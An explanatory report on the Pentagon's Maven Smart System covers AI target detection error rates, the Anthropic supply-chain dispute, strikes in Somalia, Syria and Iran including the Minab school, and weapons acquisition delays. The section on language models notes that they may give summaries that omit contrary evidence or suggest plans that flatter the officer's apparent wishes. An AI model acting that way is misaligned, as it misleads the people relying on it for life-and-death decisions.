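More than 99 in every 100 flags are wrong, even though the model's accuracy figures look excellent. An army that fired on the flagged objects without checking them would mostly hit trucks, sheds and farm machinery. If an analyst needs 30 seconds per flag, checking the whole list takes 84 hours. Twenty analysts could finish in a little over four hours, but some of the launchers would have driven away by then.

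Developers can make the model stricter, but it will then miss more real launchers. Commanders can search a smaller area where they already expect launchers, which improves the ratio of real launchers to false alarms but leaves the rest of the country unwatched. They can also require confirmation from a second kind of sensor. If that sensor confirms 90 percent of the real launchers and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the false alarms, the list shrinks to 81 launchers and about 100 mistakes. This is why Whitworth wants several overlapping sources before anyone calls an identification positive. A second sensor only helps if it makes different mistakes from the first, and a good decoy may fool both.

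So human review limits speed, and better software can raise that limit but not remove it. MSS automates tasks around the analyst, such as fetching images and passing on requests, which leaves more time for checking. A commander can use that time to have each target checked more carefully or to have more targets checked.

### Scarlet Dragon and the 20-person targeting cell

The best-known evidence for MSS comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps' headquarters and now takes place three times a year, according to the Department of War. Soldiers practice the whole sequence from finding a target to firing at it, starting with simple simulations and ending with live rounds against practice targets.

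The exercises also set the pace of software development. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how developers worked in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise that soon showed whether a new version worked. Sometimes the program gave several companies the same task and compared the results. Engineers sat beside the soldiers to teach them the system and collect complaints. When soldiers noticed that a model was doing worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it. At other times, operators switched off models whose accuracy had dropped, which is a good sign because it means they were watching the results.

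Probasco reported that the corps, using MSS, could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many people consider the most efficient in American military history. The corps' cell had about 20 staff, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell. Whitworth repeated the comparison in May 2025 and said the smaller team could "match and even exceed" the old one.

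Neither Probasco nor Whitworth published a measurement. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise, in June 2023. She chose not to publish details of a system in military use, which is reasonable but leaves "matched" undefined. The word most likely refers to how fast the cell handled targets or how many it handled, because General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps when the work began, judged the developers by targeting efficiency. Whitworth ran the agency responsible for Maven and may have been repeating her finding, so his speech adds little independent support.

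The public accounts omit how many of the 20-person cell's identifications were correct, how many civilians its strikes would have endangered, and whether the two cells faced the same workload. An exercise cannot fully reproduce a live enemy who jams signals and moves between sightings. The comparison also attributes twenty years of progress in satellites, networks and computing to MSS. The figure of 20 excludes people outside the cell who label images for NGA, retrain the models and keep the software running. The staff savings are probably still large, but the ratio of 100 to 1 does not measure AI's contribution.

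After these results, Army leaders set a goal of 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting both the targets a unit chooses and those it dismisses. If each decision needed only one person's attention, each member of a 20-person cell would have to make 50 an hour, or one every 72 seconds. That may be enough time to reject an obvious tractor, but it is very little for deciding whether a building with a launcher beside it also has people inside. Even at 1,000 decisions an hour, the invented list of 10,089 flags would take about ten hours.

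### What language models add

Computer vision produces marks on a map, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let staff ask about those marks in ordinary sentences. Palantir connects the models to MSS through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS has gathered most of the public information about these tools, though the evidence for them varies a good deal.

| Function | What it does | Basis for the claim |
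|---|---|---|
| Questions in plain language | Answers an analyst's questions about the battlefield | Sean Batir, NGA's former Maven technology chief, speaking to Manson; Palantir demonstrations |
| Patterns over time | Searches thousands of computer vision detections for changes and habits | Batir |
| Draft courses of action | Suggests plans for staff to accept or change | Batir; a 2023 Palantir demonstration with an invented scenario |
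| Maven Threads | Analyzes documents that users upload, presumably including summaries | Unpublished Palantir documents |
| Agent Studio and Maven Logic | Let staff set up assistants and build tools without writing code | Unpublished Palantir documents |
| Machine-Assisted Disclosure | Helps staff look up the rules on sharing intelligence with allies and process requests | Unpublished Palantir documents |
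| Fivefold gain in targeting speed | Adds to a tenfold gain from computer vision | One unnamed NGA official in Manson's book |

Batir is the best source because he ran the technology, gave his name and had left government in 2025. Palantir's documents are probably reliable about which features exist, but much less reliable about how well they work. The fivefold claim is the weakest, because the official gave no starting point and cited no test. If the two gains multiply, targeting would be fifty times faster than before Maven, but speeding up one step, such as writing up a request, would not speed up the whole sequence by the same factor.

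Manson told Bateman that the language models speed up the work that leads to a decision but do not find the targets. Their mistakes would therefore look different from a misplaced yellow box. A model might write a fluent summary that leaves out the one report contradicting the others, or a plan that suits what the officer seemed to want, since these models' answers tend to agree with the person asking. These mistakes would also take longer to check. An analyst can compare a box with a picture in seconds, but checking a summary requires reading the sources, which takes up the time the summary was supposed to save.

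### The dispute with Anthropic

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, the Anthropic model behind MSS's language features, to classified networks. No other leading AI company had yet put its models on those networks. The Pentagon expanded its work with Anthropic under a contract in July 2025. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." Those phrases come from a court opinion that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes.

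In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until February 27 to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on February 26.

The Pentagon argued that the law, not the supplier, should limit what the military does with a product it has bought. It said that it does not carry out mass surveillance of Americans and already has a policy on autonomous weapons. A commander who relies on a tool in wartime also needs to know in advance that it will be available, and people may disagree about whether a contract prohibits a particular operation.

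Anthropic argued that language models needed more testing and were not ready for fully autonomous weapons. Manson found its concern about surveillance harder to pin down, but noted that layers of public data can be combined into an intimate picture of anyone. According to Manson, Anthropic and the Pentagon came close to a deal, and the talks depended partly on the word "appropriate" in the Pentagon's policy on human judgment. The department can rewrite its policy on its own but would need Anthropic's agreement to change a contract clause, which helps explain why Anthropic wanted the limits in the contract and the Pentagon did not.

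Both positions were less absolute than the public argument suggested. Anthropic was willing to do some research that leads toward autonomy, since it entered a Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, though officials did not select it. Its prohibitions would also have been difficult to enforce, because no supplier can see everything the military does with its product on a classified network. A commander still approved each strike when the military used MSS, so the ban on autonomous warfare did not obviously rule out the way officials said they were using the system.

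On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, with a six-month transition (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*). The formal letters followed on March 3. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) reports that the department had never before applied the label to an American company. Unlike a canceled contract, the label also stops other contractors from using Claude in their defense work. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that if the model did not meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it.

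The courts have disagreed, in part because Hegseth used two laws. Each law led to its own designation and court case, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

| | Defense procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply-chain security law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| First ruling | March 26: suspended the designation | April 8: refused to suspend it |
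| Main ruling | August: blocked it permanently | September 25: upheld it, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin sharply criticized the Pentagon in her March ruling, and the August decision found the designation illegal and without basis, according to Prior (2026), in *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban*. The appeals judges in Washington gave more weight to the war with Iran. In April they weighed the risk of financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the department obtains vital AI during a conflict, as MeriTalk reported, and declined to intervene. In September the majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk, while Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The department's stated reasons came largely from an under secretary's memorandum, according to Bot Mutiny.

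Because the two designations are separate, Anthropic's victory in California did not lift the one in Washington. On October 13 the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Morse relied on a short record of three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

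Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff on March 6 to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 2. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). It had not finished moving classified work by September 11, so it appears to have missed the deadline by at least a week. In mid-October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, 2026).

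If Sankar is right, the Pentagon changed the language model in its main targeting software within about eight months, while also fighting a war for part of that year. That is quick for defense procurement and supports Palantir's claim that MSS can run on different companies' models. But Sankar was describing his own company's product, and successfully connecting the new models to MSS does not show that they make as few mistakes as the old one. The Pentagon has not published a comparison of the new and old models.

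## What AI-assisted targeting has done in war

American forces have used Maven's software in combat since December 2017, first in Somalia, Iraq and Syria and most heavily in Iran. The public evidence is best on speed. There is very little on accuracy because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare those strikes with others. Journalists and monitoring groups have documented many civilian deaths but can seldom connect a death to a piece of software.

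### Somalia

In November 2026 The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths in war, published an analysis of alleged American strikes in Somalia. The article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), compared the two years before Maven's models arrived at Somalia's Baledogle air base in December 2017 with the two years after. The first three rows below come from a summary of the article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row follows from them.

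| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This conclusion is weaker than the headline suggests. Shabibi names other causes for the rise and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from what the Pentagon discloses.

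Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the additional strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher death rate per strike, but that difference is uncertain. One in seven of the earlier strikes is only about nine strikes, so the rise to one in five could easily be chance.

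The strikes had begun to increase before Maven arrived. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities," which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) found that reported air strikes rose sharply after the directive. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Shabibi's "before" period therefore combines about fifteen months under the strict rule with nine months under the looser one. Comparing those nine months with the same months of 2018 would better separate the effect of Maven from that of the rule change, though the numbers would be small.

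The military's figures show a smaller increase. Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018. It attributed the increase to Somali forces, which were fighting more and collecting more information from raids, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). Maven may still have contributed, since its purpose was to find more targets. If it helped cause some of the additional strikes, a calculation of deaths per strike would not capture that effect.

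However, the early models probably worked too badly to have had much effect, and analysts in Somalia soon stopped using them. According to Katrina Manson's book on Maven, the first generation was less than 30 percent accurate in unfamiliar terrain and at times less than 10 percent, although those figures are not specific to Somalia.

The military's choice of Somalia for these early models is troubling in itself. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), the Airwars version of the analysis, Shabibi quotes Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration work, calling the country "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" there, but the risk to Somali civilians was no lower.

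The article contains no reply from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson told the reporters that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. Palantir joined the project after 2017, so its answer provides little information about the software that reached Somalia that year.

### The vehicle at Barisha

A strike in Syria is more clearly linked to Maven. In October 2019 American special forces raided a compound near Barisha to capture or kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. Most of the surveillance aircraft were watching the compound. Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle about 300 meters away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

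The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. A third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. He told the American broadcaster NPR that the three were farm laborers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results, Shabibi reports.

Maven performed well by engineers' standards because it found a real vehicle that people had overlooked. Without the alert, the vehicle might well have driven on unnoticed. The dispute is about whether the men inside were a threat. Object detection cannot determine that, so the commander had to judge it during the raid. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book, and the Pentagon has not published its own account.

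### The first month of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces used the Maven Smart System (MSS) to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before MSS, but it gives no earlier figure and cites no test. The tenfold figure may come from the unnamed NGA official in Manson's book who credited computer vision with speeding up targeting by that much. If so, it describes targeting speed, not the number of targets struck. The number of targets a force can hit in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles it has in range and how long it has had to prepare.

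American planners had kept target lists for a possible war with Iran for decades, and they added hundreds of locations in the final weeks before it began, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). By March 11, Central Command had hit 5,500 targets. The total reached 13,000 after a month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. After the opening day, the average was only about 400 a day. The first day's total mainly reflects how many targets planners had ready. The later average is better evidence of what MSS contributed, because by then staff had to find, check and rank new targets during the war. Nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the same forces would have hit without the software.

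Officials have confirmed part of MSS's role. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools had cut processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on MSS to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Anonymous sources told the Post that MSS also supplied coordinates and evaluated strikes afterwards. According to The Decoder, it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

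By contrast, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says that the military's AI is designed mostly for unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites such as bases come from lists that people have compiled over years. Both accounts could be true if MSS mainly ranked and processed targets that analysts had already found. In that case, "suggesting" a target would often mean selecting an entry from an old database, and the suggestion's accuracy would depend on that entry.

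The speed of targeting did not decide the war. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted," but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory." He was criticizing strategy more than software, but his point does mean that the number of targets struck is a poor measure of what MSS achieved.

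### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues report in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* that a preliminary military investigation found in March that the United States was responsible. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the conflict uses. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, while O'Connor gives a total of 156 dead, including 120 children.

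The school shared a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy and had once been part of the same base. Satellite images show that a fence went up around the school between 2013 and 2016. They also show that the site lost its watchtowers and gained three entrances for the public, markings for a sports field, and blue and pink walls. American forces were attacking the base and had the school on their target list as well.

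Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation. People briefed on the investigation told Barnes and colleagues that Central Command officers took the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that still labeled the building a military target. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noted the changes at the site in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The Decoder also reports that the images used were seven years old. If so, their age is only part of the explanation, because images from 2019 would already have shown the fence and the separate entrances.

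Senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, according to sources in Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency," in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The alerts were built into the Pentagon's own target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). These sources are anonymous and the Pentagon has not confirmed their account, but it is specific and fits the preliminary finding.

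The evidence for over-reliance on AI is weaker. O'Connor lists it among the causes given in media reports that cite American officials. But the officials who spoke to Barnes and colleagues in March said investigators had looked at AI models and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. A former senior defense official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not been on a list before Maven was involved. Palantir declined to comment to the Post.

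MSS could still have played a smaller role. Software can work as designed and still pass on a false entry, and MSS may have moved this one toward a strike faster than older systems would have. The military bought MSS largely to bring scattered data together, but the note that could have saved the school was in a tool that nobody had connected to the target database.

The military made the same kind of mistake before it had such software. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting air strike killed three people. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin."

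Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by 90 percent, Michigan Public (2026) reported. These teams help commanders confirm that targets are military and draw up lists of places not to strike, including schools. Finding errors like the Minab entry was part of their job, though nobody has shown that a full team would have caught it in 2026.

The official inquiry has not been published. A general from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and Central Command then held on to it. A US official told Cohen that the delay was because the failures went back years and involved several layers, so they needed further examination. By early July, the Pentagon had also not asked the DIA for the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. The official said the outside inquiry was meant to replace that review, but another source said both could have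 been done at the same time.

Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Trump, who had at first blamed Iran, said that month he did not think there could be "a conclusive report." In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds 'cascade of preventable failures' behind US strike on Minab* (2026) cited officials involved in the investigation for new details, including that the military knew within hours that it was responsible. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, so its account needs independent confirmation. The Pentagon had still released nothing by November 26.

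Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the preliminary findings already show a violation of the laws of war, because the military failed to take all feasible precautions. That argument does not depend on whether AI played any part.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American officials often respond to concerns about AI in war by citing Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person activates it, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected.

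The directive has three main requirements:

- Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."
- The military must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and train the people who use it.
- Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding.

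The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. It calls for "appropriate" human judgment, and how much is appropriate depends on the circumstances. Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review, and neither do some defensive systems that a person supervises, such as guns that protect a ship from incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

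The directive is also about weapons, while MSS is software that helps people decide where to aim them. Under the directive, a Tomahawk that flies to coordinates chosen by an officer is not an autonomous weapon, no matter how the officer got them. So the military could have fully complied with the directive at Minab. In November 2026, a United Nations conference was considering whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Shabibi, its definition would also exclude systems such as Maven, because it covers only systems that both select and strike a target.

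### Whether human review can keep up

People approved the strikes at Barisha and Minab, so human approval alone is not enough protection. Critics argue that faster software weakens it further. Feldstein told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence on a target. He also thinks a flaw in the software's design can have outsized effects, because software now does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. Jack Shanahan, Maven's founding general and usually a supporter of military AI, warned of "short-circuiting critical human review."

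The argument is strongest for targets that appear during a battle, when a launcher may drive away while an analyst checks it. It explains Minab less well, because the school had stood in the same place for years and planners had time to check it before the war. If a fresh check took half an hour, 50 analysts could have checked 1,000 fixed targets in ten hours. The Israeli military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. If CNN's sources are right, commanders were short of time mainly because they chose to go ahead without the checks.

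Supporters of the technology reply that it could have prevented the strike. Albergotti points out that an internet search would have found the school, and that computer vision can compare old and new satellite images for changes. By his account, human reviewers normally check targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send any anomaly for such a comparison. It is unclear whether anyone requested one at Minab. In that process, the software looks for changes only after a person notices something odd, and a reviewer working from old information would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

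The military could instead run the comparison on every target. Buildings change for all sorts of reasons, so this would produce many false alarms, but an analyst would only have to spend some time checking them. The same kind of mistake can kill people when software is searching for things to attack. AI's error rates in finding targets therefore understate how well suited it is to looking for reasons not to strike.

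Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, said that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error. He thinks whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

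CSIS says MSS can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality." That may be true when staff use the saved time for checking, but CSIS cites no error rates from combat as evidence. The Pentagon could calculate these rates by recording which strikes used AI and investigating each one afterwards. But more than four months after Minab, it had not even ordered the standard intelligence review.

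## Why a major weapon program takes more than twelve years

Project Maven grew largely outside the conventional route for buying weapons. Most ships, missiles and aircraft must follow that route, and the costliest are legally classed as major defense acquisition programs (MDAPs). A program qualifies if the Pentagon expects to spend more than $1 billion on its research and development or more than $4.5 billion on procurement, in 2024 dollars. The average of more than twelve years in GAO's July 2026 assessment is for these programs.

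### The conventional route

Before the 2025 reforms, a new weapon program began with JCIDS, the joint requirements process. The service that wanted the weapon first wrote an Initial Capabilities Document, which described something American forces could not do and several possible remedies. If the remedy was new equipment, the service later wrote a Capability Development Document. That document set measurable performance targets, the number of weapons needed and the dates troops should have them by.

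A gatekeeper on the Joint Staff checked each document and sent it to interested offices across the department. The service was expected to settle every serious objection before the document went through a series of boards to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council. The council consisted of the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a senior officer from each service. After 2018 these joint bodies handled only requirements that affected more than one service, and each service's chief approved the rest. CRS notes that the process worked by consensus, which could delay or prevent a useful weapon.

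Joint Staff guidance allowed 103 days to review a Capability Development Document. GAO's *Weapon System Requirements* (2021) sampled 12 documents and found that none met that target, which was not based on evidence. *Report on Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS)* (Mansouri, McGrath and colleagues, 2022) modeled the process with data on 20 Navy documents. The simulated average time to prepare and approve both documents was 852 days, and it fell to 309 days when the researchers substituted the shorter procedure that Special Operations Command uses. The sample is small and comes from one service, and the researchers had no data on how complex the weapons were.

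An approved need did not guarantee a program. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, an official guide for the department's buyers, every program had to enter the route through a Materiel Development Decision. Analysts then compared possible solutions, and the program went through three milestones. At each one, either the Pentagon's acquisition chief or the service's could stop it.

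| Stage | What it produces | Who can stop it | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint requirements | A description of the gap, then performance targets for a weapon | The joint council and its boards, or the service's chief | 852 days for both documents |
| Analysis of alternatives | A comparison of ways to fill the gap | The acquisition chief, at Milestone A | Varies widely |
| Technology maturation | Prototypes and a preliminary design | The acquisition chief, at Milestone B | Varies widely |
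| Development contract | A detailed design and test models | The acquisition chief, at Milestone C | About 7½ years, together with the next stage |
| Early production and testing | Weapons for the first units and evidence that they work | The acquisition chief, who decides on full-rate production | Included above |

The 24 program managers surveyed for GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (2015) had spent more than two years on average completing the documents for their latest milestone. The work took 5,600 staff days. Some documents passed through as many as 56 organizations at eight levels, and reviews took up about half of the time. Most managers thought the reviews added high value to only a tenth of the documents. The survey is old, and managers are hardly neutral about the people who review them. Engineers can keep working while others write the documents, so not all of the two years is delay.

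### What the average measures

The July 2026 assessment covered 104 programs, on which the department plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion. The twelve-year average applies only to the 75 major defense acquisition programs (MDAPs) among them. It measures the time from the start of a program to "initial operational capability," when some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it.

The twelve-year figure is the total length of a program, so some headlines are wrong to describe it as "12 years behind schedule." Actual delays are shorter but still serious. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines* reports that a group of 13 Navy destroyers is 55 months behind schedule.

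The average is also partly a forecast. The 43 MDAPs that had already delivered took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 had set a delivery date but not reached it, and they expected to take an average of 149 months, or about 12.4 years. The average for all 60 is about 11.4 years, so the headline figure appears to describe only the 17 that had not yet delivered. GAO expects the headline figure to rise. In the past year, eight programs postponed tests or other important steps without moving their delivery dates, and six more were still working out new dates.

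The average excludes much of the requirements work, which comes before a program formally starts, and the years it can take to equip the rest of the force after the first units are ready. It also excludes programs that never deliver. The Space Force spent 13 years and more than $7 billion on a new control system for GPS satellites before canceling it in April 2026.

Looking only at current programs probably exaggerates the typical length, because slow programs stay on the list longer than fast ones. Anton (2026), in *Recent Improvements in Acquisition Speed to Initial Operational Capability (IOC)*, gives a historical average of about 7½ years for major defense acquisition programs (MDAPs), usually counted from Milestone B. About a quarter took less than five years. Programs that passed Milestone B since 2010 averaged 5.6 years, compared with 8.7 for earlier ones. The real improvement may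 be smaller, because the newer group leaves out programs that haven't finished, such as one that began in 2015 and needs 14 years.

### Why programs start too soon and stop too late

Paperwork explains only part of the time. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (June 2026) also blames incentives. The budget process requires the department to secure money for future years before it fully understands what a weapon needs, what it will cost and whether the technology is ready. Officials then hurry to sign large development contracts, partly to keep factories in business and partly because another program may take money they have not committed. They too often measure success by how much they have spent.

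These pressures encourage optimism, because a manager who admits doubts may lose funding to one who promises a firm date. Once a contract is signed, jobs and budget plans soon depend on it. When problems appear, the Pentagon usually buys fewer weapons, drops features or accepts faulty weapons late. GAO calls this pattern "fail slow."

The Navy's Constellation frigate shows how a hurried start can lead to delay. The Navy planned to buy 20 ships and committed more than $3.4 billion to six of them before it had finished the basic design. In November 2025 it canceled all but two, and it has since been reviewing what use those two would be.

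A late program also makes other programs harder to pay for. Because the KC-46 tanker aircraft is late, the Air Force has to spend money keeping 40- or 50-year-old tankers in service, which leaves less to fix the problems delaying the new ones.

### Fixed requirements and the minimum viable product

Long programs encourage the services to ask for too much. If the next chance to buy a fighter is decades away, every office has a reason to insist on the features it wants now, and each new technology can delay the whole program.

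The companies GAO studied reduce this pressure by planning later versions from the beginning. They review the case for a product at least every six months and leave out technology that is not ready. They also hold back most of the money until they have a proven design for the minimum viable product.

Only 16 of the 48 weapon programs that GAO questioned for its 2026 assessment had developed such a product or planned to do so in full. Forty-five collected feedback from users or intended to, but feedback is of limited use once the requirements are fixed. For example, the Army brings soldiers in about every six months to comment on the XM30, its next infantry fighting vehicle, but highly detailed requirements already define the vehicle.

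Private companies are an imperfect comparison because their products are often less complex than weapons, as GAO acknowledged in 2015. A navy cannot launch a rough first version of a submarine and replace the hull a year later, but it can replace the software and sensors if the designers made them easy to remove. The approach therefore suits some parts of a large weapon much better than others. The Pentagon has not adopted most of the auditors' recommendations, so there is little direct evidence of how much time they would save.

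### Why the five-year route has not solved the problem

The middle tier of acquisition (MTA) is a faster route meant to prototype or field a system within five years. It exempts programs from most of the conventional requirements process and milestones. The department plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of its largest MTA programs.

Many of these programs begin before their technology is ready. The Pentagon rates technology on a nine-point scale, and GAO generally considers a technology mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered the middle tier with immature technologies, some at level 3 or 4. Pentagon policy is partly responsible. The middle tier is not meant for programs focused mainly on developing technology, but the policy also allows programs to use it to mature a capability.

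The five-year limit covers only a program's time in the middle tier, so a program can finish its prototype there, move to the conventional route and continue for years. The Air Force's plan to put new engines on its B-52 bombers started in the middle tier and will take 14 years in total to deliver a first capability. Other efforts end without a usable weapon, as when the Navy stopped work early on a hypersonic anti-ship missile.

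The F-15EX fighter did much better, entering the middle tier with mature technology and reaching full-rate production within five years. But it is a new version of an aircraft that the Air Force has flown for decades, so its success is weak evidence that the route would work for a new design.

GAO recommended that programs on fast routes start only with mature technology or develop immature technology separately, and the department agreed. This would make the five-year limit more realistic and failures cheaper. It would not necessarily bring new technology to troops sooner, since engineers would still have to do the early work, but before the five years began.

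### The Army's augmented-reality headset

The Army used the faster routes to buy the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a headset based on Microsoft's HoloLens. It was supposed to put maps, night vision and the view from a rifle's sight in front of a soldier's eyes. In November 2018 the Army gave Microsoft an other transaction agreement (OTA), a flexible contract for prototypes that is exempt from most standard procurement rules. The potential value eventually reached about $22 billion over ten years. Chomsky reports in *U.S. Army to place nearly 10,000 IVAS headsets in storage* that the Army first planned to field the headset in 2021.

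| Version | Number | Operational test with soldiers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, bought in 2022 | About 5,000 | Soldiers gave negative feedback | Storage |
| 1.1, bought in 2023 | About 5,000 | None | Storage |
| 1.2, prototype begun in December 2022 | 400 for use in designing a successor | Planned for April 2025, then canceled | Never fielded |

Early versions of the Army's IVAS headset reportedly gave some soldiers headaches, eyestrain and nausea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026). In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Army had not set suitable measures of whether soldiers would accept the headset, and warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion. The Army still bought the 1.1 version the following year.

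In April 2025 the Army let Microsoft transfer the contract to Anduril, a newer defense company. It also gave up on testing, producing or fielding any version of IVAS, according to the Pentagon's independent test office (DOT&E) in *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*. The estimated cost, including development of all three versions, is $1.8 billion, or roughly $180,000 for each headset in storage.

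IVAS had much of what reformers recommend. The Army used a flexible contract, built three versions in seven years and collected comments from soldiers throughout. According to GAO, it had developed a minimum viable product by the end but never fielded one. But the Army ordered thousands of headsets before any version had passed a realistic test. Building in rounds saves money only if a bad result in one round can stop the next order. Version 1.2 still put too much weight on soldiers' helmets and performed poorly in low light. The designers had also made the parts hard to replace, so the Army cannot update the headsets it has.

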